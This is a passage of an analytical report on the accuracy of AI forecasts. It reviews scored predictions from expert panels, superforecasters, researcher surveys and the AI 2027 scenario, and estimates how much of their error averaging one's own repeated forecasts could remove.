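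Evidence about forecasts of ten years or more is scarce, even though people have made many of them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that old forecasts of this kind teach us little. Some are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without defining such a machine. Others were precise, like a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but most came with no stated probability, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. Researchers also rarely had forecasts from a simple method, such as extending the trend, for comparison.

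Muehlhauser considered psychologist Philip Tetlock's work the closest thing to an exception. But when Tetlock published results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, that particular borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers classed forecasters as experts if they had worked on the topic professionally.

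| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Direction of the average error | Too high | Too low |

Experts were clearly better at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting border changes. Their 25-year nuclear forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.12 for answering 0% for every country. So long-range forecasting is possible for some questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. AI timelines seem to mix the two, since forecasters can measure the growth in computing power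 but have no accepted theory of how much is enough.

The last row of the table shows shared biases, which averaging cannot remove. Forecasters as a group expected too many new nuclear powers and too few border changes, although the second error was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts.

Averaging across people helped, most of all at 25 years, when a plain average was slightly better than a more complex method for combining what different people know. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at this distance forecasters disagree mainly because of noise, which a plain average removes well. But they again mean noise across people. No forecaster answered the same question twice, so we can't tell from the study whether someone's second 25-year forecast would have improved on the first.

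The study does allow one comparison of people with themselves, because each forecaster gave probabilities for three horizons. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening every five years, it has a 19% chance of happening within 10 years and a 41% chance within 25. When people gave a five-year probability of 10% or more, their probabilities for the longer horizons were usually lower than a constant risk implies. They may have anchored on their first number and adjusted too little, or they may have thought the risk would fall. Someone who anchors this way will probably do so again next month. Someone forecasting AI timelines who starts with a probability for 2030 and works outwards could therefore make the same mistake in every forecast, and averaging the forecasts would not remove it.

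All of this evidence comes from a small and hurried study. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. The researchers deliberately chose slow-changing questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the period was calm, whereas AI progress has been fast and turbulent.

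A single event can change which group has the better forecasting record. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used, the experts' average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 compared with 0.73. Human-level AI is also a single event, so its date alone will be weak evidence of whose forecasting method was better, including whether averaging helped.

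### The steps from the laboratory to AI timelines

The case for averaging your own AI timelines depends on several steps, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Averaging two guesses helps ordinary people with questions of fact | Measured many times, with small gains |
| It also helps with future events | Measured up to two weeks ahead, with one small gain and one failure |
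| Experts vary when nothing new has happened | Measured in medicine and other fields, but assumed for AI forecasters |
| Averaging an expert's own answers makes them more accurate | Assumed; people who practised counting stars gained little or nothing |
| Noise causes much of the error in forecasts | Measured up to 60 days ahead, but mixed with personal bias |
| Averaging helps with forecasts decades ahead | Measured across people in two small groups, but assumed for one person |

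Researchers could test the parts of the argument about experts without waiting for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel about nearer milestones. It could ask some members a few dozen such questions twice, without showing them their first answers, and score both answers and their average once the results are in. The gap between rounds would have to be short, perhaps a week, because a new model released in between would give people a good reason to change their answers. With dozens of questions, few people would remember their exact answers. The test would show how noisy AI experts are and whether averaging helps them over a year or so, but it would still be an assumption that the same holds over twenty years.

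## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Most scored forecasts made since 2022 underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow. Forecasters did better on some benchmarks, and they overestimated AI's hold on public attention. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, so the record covers only nearer questions, most of them one to three years ahead.

### Eighteen months of forecasts from one panel

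Many recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in summer 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's full report on the project, describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers, which matters when comparing the experts with people who build AI systems.

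Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and made forecasts he calls formal but rushed. In October 2026 he compared his forecasts and those of other groups with the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours 6 minutes by spring 2026 |
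| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and a model's score is the share it solves. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most people's. He also expected 97% in 2030, a level that AI had almost reached more than three years early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the panel experts' median forecasts for the set's undergraduate-level problems as 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. LiveCodeBench Pro is a similar test made up of difficult programming problems. Todd's forecast for it was also well above every group's average, but still far too low.

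METR's time horizon measures how long a software task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. At 80% reliability, a horizon of three hours means the model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a person three hours. The model may finish much faster. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because models fail more often on longer tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the milestone to April, presumably because the model came out then. The result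 passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Todd's forecast of six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, looked on track in October.

Annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, was the only measure that Todd may have overestimated. His median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, although his range allowed for a lower figure.

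Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued. He also misread benchmark scores. If a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

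Todd's scoring is useful because he gives numbers and includes his own failures, but he chose which forecasts to revisit. The five forecasts that were too low are also much weaker evidence than five independent errors would be, because a single burst of progress in 2025 and 2026 raised the mathematics scores, the programming scores and probably the revenue.

### Forecasts that were about right, and some that were too fast

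A different group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a request from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, to forecast the year's results. They were the mostly junior AI professionals described earlier, who expect human-level AI soon. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
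|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real faults in Python software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
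| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running. The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Half a year later, Todd gave a lower figure, 32%, for the end of 2026.

The group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some forecasters argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is past its halfway point and that companies train their models specifically to do well on it. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. The group's forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

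The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.26, so the median forecaster did about as well as someone who answered 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many people had doubted that a model could give a beginner real help with such weapons.

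Forecasters' largest errors were underestimating revenue growth and overestimating the rise in public concern about technology, which barely changed. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold after Epoch AI's correction of an outdated starting figure. Forecasters mostly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct.

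An earlier check found a similar split between benchmarks and wider measures. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that had paid people for accurate predictions about AI. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a smaller degree, economic indicators.

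Bold AI predictions by famous people have often failed because they expected progress too soon. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It also includes predictions by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year. By September 2026, the site had settled five predictions, and one had come true. That rate doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general, because the site collects the most attention-grabbing claims.

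Todd judges the company leaders only slightly too optimistic, based on how late they were. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. An error of a year is small for a forecast of a date, and by that standard the leaders did better than the superforecasters, even though the Ledger marks both of these predictions as missed.

### Experts against superforecasters since 2022

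Both sets of forecasts above cover periods of less than two years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a slightly longer test. The 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, forecast in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others to be accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

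Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

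The AI questions look different. For each one, the institute reports the probability that each group had given to the result that actually occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
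| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages depend partly on how finely each question divided the possible scores, so they are better for comparing the two groups than for judging either one alone. The experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but even the experts thought an Olympiad gold medal by then was very unlikely.

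One likely reason the two groups were equally accurate overall is that experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate elsewhere. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median expert forecast a cost of $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the real cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. A general tendency to expect fast progress would produce this pattern even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

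Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but no better than extending the trend.

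### A Millennium problem by 2054

The largest recorded error in AI forecasts concerns mathematics. It comes from a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. In the 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, the gap between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" showed how strongly a question's wording can affect the answer.

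AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the survey method using the 2023 round. The organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The invitation did not mention risk, and participants were paid. For most questions, each version went to a random 5% to 50% of participants, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts found one bias in the opposite direction, because researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others but were less likely to respond.

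One question in the survey asks when AI will be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the combined answer in the 2023 round was 27 years, or about 2050. Researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals in 22 years. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers took part in December 2024, and the median date for the unsolved problems was about 2054. If the two figures are comparable, the expected date had moved later by about four years just before AI improved sharply at mathematics.

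On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). A month later, OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists both results among the year's main examples of AI in mathematics, along with a second Navier–Stokes proof that needs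 no outside force on the fluid.

The survey's median was therefore 28 years too late. A median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be, since someone whose median is 2054 might give 2026 a 10% chance or almost none. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

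The LEAP panel came closer, though its question was easier. In the second wave, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the experts' forecast as 60% by 2040. Sarma and colleagues point out that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Even the most confident had no particular reason to expect it within thirteen months. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

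AI Impacts defends the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, and says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Still, that median came from more than 1,000 specialists, and most of them were wrong in the same direction.

### Keeping pace with AI 2027

A scenario can be scored in another way, because it makes many dated predictions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies automate their own software work and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, measured how fast real events were progressing compared with it. A pace of 1 means events happen on the predicted dates, and a pace of 0.5 means they take twice as long.

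For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and it predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress overall was moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But the best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, well below the predicted 85%. AI's speed-up of software research was also behind schedule, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the one that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

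The exact figure depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging all the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they trusted less. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of Lifland and Kokotajlo's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

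In July 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a note that new data pointed to about 75%. The following month, they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of this rise may not reflect faster progress, because they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Progress on one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, had been slow. Their biggest error was in predicting how much AI would matter to the American public. They also thought that a chapter in which China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a top priority had not come true.

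If the true pace were 75% of that in *AI 2027* and stayed there, events that the story puts a year away would take 16 months. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. They are grading their own work, but the predictions were public beforehand and anyone can check most of the numbers. The story also described what they considered the most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median dates, so they expected events to happen somewhat later than in the story. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, though too cautious about revenue. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

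### Dates for human-level AI

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't guarantee an accurate forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, because benchmarks test short, clearly defined problems and most jobs consist of other kinds of work. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the year. The group with later timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the tournament, too, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no relationship with people's views about long-term risks.

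The tournament's AI timeline questions have not resolved yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts of when "advanced AI" will exist, defined as a single system that can pass a two-hour test of seeming human, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the nine AI experts said 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. That question will resolve in a little over three years, and a yes would be a much worse error for the superforecasters than any in the table above.

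Some participants also contradicted themselves within a single survey. After the tournament, the institute asked them for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. It also asked for the chance of growth above 15% in any year up to 2100, without tying it to AI. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Yet the median superforecaster gave 3.8% for the first and 3% for the second. Among the 23 AI experts who answered, the medians were 15% and 5%.

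*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters' published dates for AGI. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Todd was the only one who moved earlier in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it earlier. Nobody knows yet which of these revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

The LEAP panel comes closest to showing how much the same people's long-range answers change. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier, about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters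 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the whole group, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. The downward moves are hard to explain by the news alone, since AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected in those months, but the survey can't separate second thoughts from noise.

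## How much of the error in AI forecasts could self-averaging remove?

Self-averaging could probably remove less than 10% of the squared error, if future errors resemble those of the past two years. Averaging your own forecasts cancels only noise, and most of the recent error seems common to nearly all forecasters. But that record is short, and nobody has measured how noisy AI experts' forecasts are.

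### When everyone is three years late

Suppose forecasts of a milestone have a noise variance of 1 and a personal-bias variance of 2, the ratio from the casino contests. Suppose also that forecasters share a bias and, as a group, expect the milestone three years too late. By the formula for repeated guesses, one guess has a mean squared error of 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Averaging unlimited guesses from the same person removes the noise and leaves 11. The typical error, the square root of this, falls from 3.46 years to 3.32, or by less than two months.

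| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 12 | 3.46 years |
| Average of two guesses from one person | 11.5 | 3.39 years |
| Average of endless guesses from one person | 11 | 3.32 years |
| Average of one guess each from ten people | 9.3 | 3.05 years |
| One guess, if the shared bias were two years | 7 | 2.65 years |

Even averaging ten people's forecasts is only a little better than using one person's here, because everyone shares 9 of the 12 units of error. Reducing the shared bias by about two months would help an expert as much as averaging an unlimited number of their own guesses. Learning one relevant fact that the whole field has overlooked could easily help more.

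Averaging endless guesses from one person would remove all of the noise variance, and averaging two would remove half of it. In this example, that is 8% of the squared error for endless guesses and 4% for two.

The error in a group's median forecast gives a rough idea of how large the shared error is, because most of the noise and personal bias cancels out across several hundred answers. Some of the remaining error is luck, which averaging can't remove either. If a milestone arrives unusually early, everyone's forecast is too late, including forecasts from people who reasoned well.

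### Misses on one side

In the forecasts that Todd reviewed, most group medians were below the actual result. If noise and personal bias caused most of the error, forecasts would scatter on both sides of the result and the medians would land close to it. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three had results within the range he gave and two were far too low. He also judged that, of the informal expectations he published in March 2025, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. All five or six of his clear misses were therefore underestimates. If each miss had been equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the others, the chance of all falling on the same side would be 1 in 16 for five misses or 1 in 32 for six.

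Large groups made the same kind of error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the latest set of problems, about five years earlier than the median forecast. The set changes over time, so later scores could be lower. An expert who averaged two of their own forecasts would almost certainly have missed GPT-5.2's result too.

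Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, 32% against a result of 94%, shows what a second guess could have done.

| Second guess | Average with 32% | Distance below 94% | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 68 points | 4,624 |
| None | 32% | 62 points | 3,844 |
| 50% | 41% | 53 points | 2,809 |
| 100% | 66% | 28 points | 784 |

The second guess would have had to be above 94% to bracket the result, which left only six points of the scale. Experiments with true answers close to 0% or 100% had the same problem. But Todd's first guess was so low that averaging it with any higher second guess, even an impossible 100%, would have reduced the error, while any lower one would have increased it.

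Someone who simply asks themselves again has no particular reason to give a higher answer. If 32% was typical of Todd's answers, and they varied by about 10 points from one asking to the next, the expected squared error would be about 3,944 for a single guess and about 3,894 for the average of two, a reduction of about 1%.

### Halfway between two trends

Todd's early forecasts, which often landed halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that continued, were a compromise inside one head.

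The compromise was reasonable because it had the lower expected error. If the slower trend leads to AI that can complete two-hour tasks by the end of the year and the faster one to eight-hour tasks, a forecaster who thinks both equally likely would say five hours. That forecast is three hours off whichever trend holds, for a squared error of 9. Picking one trend gives a squared error of either 0 or 36, which averages 18. The compromise turned out to be much too slow, but it was still more accurate than the slower trend.

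Self-averaging would have added almost nothing to Todd's forecast, because he had already averaged his two views before he wrote down a number. If asked again a month later, he would presumably have weighed the same two trends in much the same way. Even if his preference had swung between them from week to week, averaging would have brought him back to the middle position he had already taken.

He also says he gave too little weight to the chance of progress speeding up even more. If the truth lies beyond both views an expert is considering, no weighted average of them can reach it. The expert needs a view outside that range, and repeating the question is a poor way to find one.

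### Eighteen months may be a single draw

If a single burst of progress caused Todd's five or six misses, they are close to one draw. That makes them weak evidence for a large shared bias, because we can infer little from them about which side the next misses will fall on.

Some older forecasts expected slightly too much progress, though the gaps are small enough to be chance. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that their answers implied about 3.9 milestones would be reached by January 2022, and two were. Forecasts that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2019 implied 1.65, and one was reached.

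AI reached two of the milestones, both earlier than forecast. The 2016 group gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the best poker players by mid-2021, and it did so in July 2019. They gave the same chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and it did so in March 2020. Researchers surveyed only five or six months before the Atari result became public still predicted 2024. But the 2016 group also expected AI to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by about mid-2020, and it had not done so when Zhang and colleagues published their paper.

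Scoring only the milestones already reached would suggest that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow. Including the ones that failed to arrive on time gives a different picture, but it may understate AI progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of those milestones might already have been feasible but untested.

An expert who corrects for a shared bias therefore takes a risk. Someone who decides their forecasts run three years late and moves every date three years earlier will be right if the pattern continues. But if their next forecasts would have been three years too early, the corrected ones will be six years too early. Self-averaging is safer only because it barely moves the forecast.

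### How noisy are AI experts?

The other half of the calculation is the size of the noise, and here the evidence is indirect.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses data from 2,058 people who answered the same 49 ordinary survey questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question in each round, the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.61. Under the paper's model, 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable and 39% was noise. The noise share in the casino contests was about a third. If AI experts were as noisy as these survey respondents, and the shared bias were again three years, averaging endless guesses would remove about 10% of the squared error instead of 8%. But the survey questions did not ask for forecasts, and an expert with a well-known position may be much more consistent.

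Zhang and colleagues came closer to the subject by asking the same people for AI forecasts again, which, as far as they knew, nobody had done before. They wrote to all 352 researchers from the 2016 survey, and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. The group's combined date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

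The combined figure covers two forms of the question, and the answers to each changed differently. Each person got the same form both times. The 27 people who gave a number of years had a median answer of 47 years in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, so their date moved from about 2063 to about 2059. The other 22 gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. Their median fell from 10% to 4% for 20 years ahead and from 22% to 10% for 40 years ahead, even though those dates were three years later in 2019. A statistical test found a change only in the second group.

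None of this measures the noise. More than three years passed between the two rounds, so people had good reasons to change their minds, and a group's median can stay the same even when its members' forecasts change a lot in opposite directions.

Data from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give a rough upper limit on how much error self-averaging could remove. When panel members rated AI's importance by 2040 a second time, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels. If all of that variation was noise, split equally between the two answers, each answer would contain noise of about 0.6 levels, and averaging the two would reduce it to about 0.45.

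The true figure is probably lower, because some experts changed their answers in response to news. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. A shift of that size across a whole group is unlikely to be noise. We also can't convert 0.6 levels into a share of the total error without knowing the right answer, which nobody will have before 2040.

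### When the wording moves the answer

Some changes in a person's forecast come from how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast time until a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 34 years when the question asked for a probability and 17 when it asked for a year.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the effect is just as visible in the raw 2023 answers, before any curve-fitting. Researchers asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only for 40 years ahead. For the automation of every occupation, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, while researchers in the other group gave a median chance of only 10% within 50 years.

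Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019 with a slightly different definition. They report that asking for a year made timelines 57% shorter, but their estimate is a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which means about 43% shorter if they used natural logarithms. They also caution that their regression results would not survive a correction for the number of variables they tested. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since AI Impacts also found the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

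Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations makes an even larger difference. The table shows the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%, as Grace and colleagues report it.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The first two rows are now out of date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey's date for occupations as 122 years away. The 2023 dates are ageing too, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented AI Impacts' next survey as showing advanced AI "sooner than we thought". The gap matters more here, and it was more than 60 years in all three surveys even though the dates moved a lot.

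A framing effect differs from noise because it pushes answers in the same direction every time. If an expert always answers the question "in which year is there a 50% chance?", the wording affects every answer in the same way. Averaging a hundred of those answers will not reduce the effect, so it behaves like bias in the error formula.

If the expert changes the wording between two answers, however, the effect of the wording changes too, and averaging can cancel part of it. Suppose one person had given both dates from the 2023 survey, 2040 for one form of the question and 2057 for the other. Their average is mid-2048. If the milestone arrives in 2045, the two answers are 5 and 12 years off, and the average is only 3.5 years off. If it arrives in 2030, they are 10 and 27 years off, and the average is 18.5 years off. The average is then worse than the earlier date, though its squared error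 is still lower than the expected squared error of picking one of the two at random.

The main argument for using both forms is that nobody has shown which is more accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that combining judgments is almost always better than picking one judge, even if the judges are biased, unless you can identify the best one with certainty. The recent record gives some reason to prefer the form that produces earlier dates. If that form is more accurate, averaging the two will forecast progress that is too slow, as Todd's compromise between two trends did.

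Averaging also makes sense only if both questions are about the same event. They clearly are when someone gives a year on one occasion and a probability on another, but this is less clear for questions about tasks and occupations. Adamczewski combined those and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, though he was only moderately confident that this was an improvement. One of his reasons for combining them was that people had quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so readers mostly saw the earlier one.

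All these comparisons are between different people, because AI Impacts gave each respondent only one form. Someone who answered both forms in a row might notice that their answers conflict and adjust the second to fit the first. There is no evidence yet on how large the effect is within one person.

### How large would a direct test have to be?

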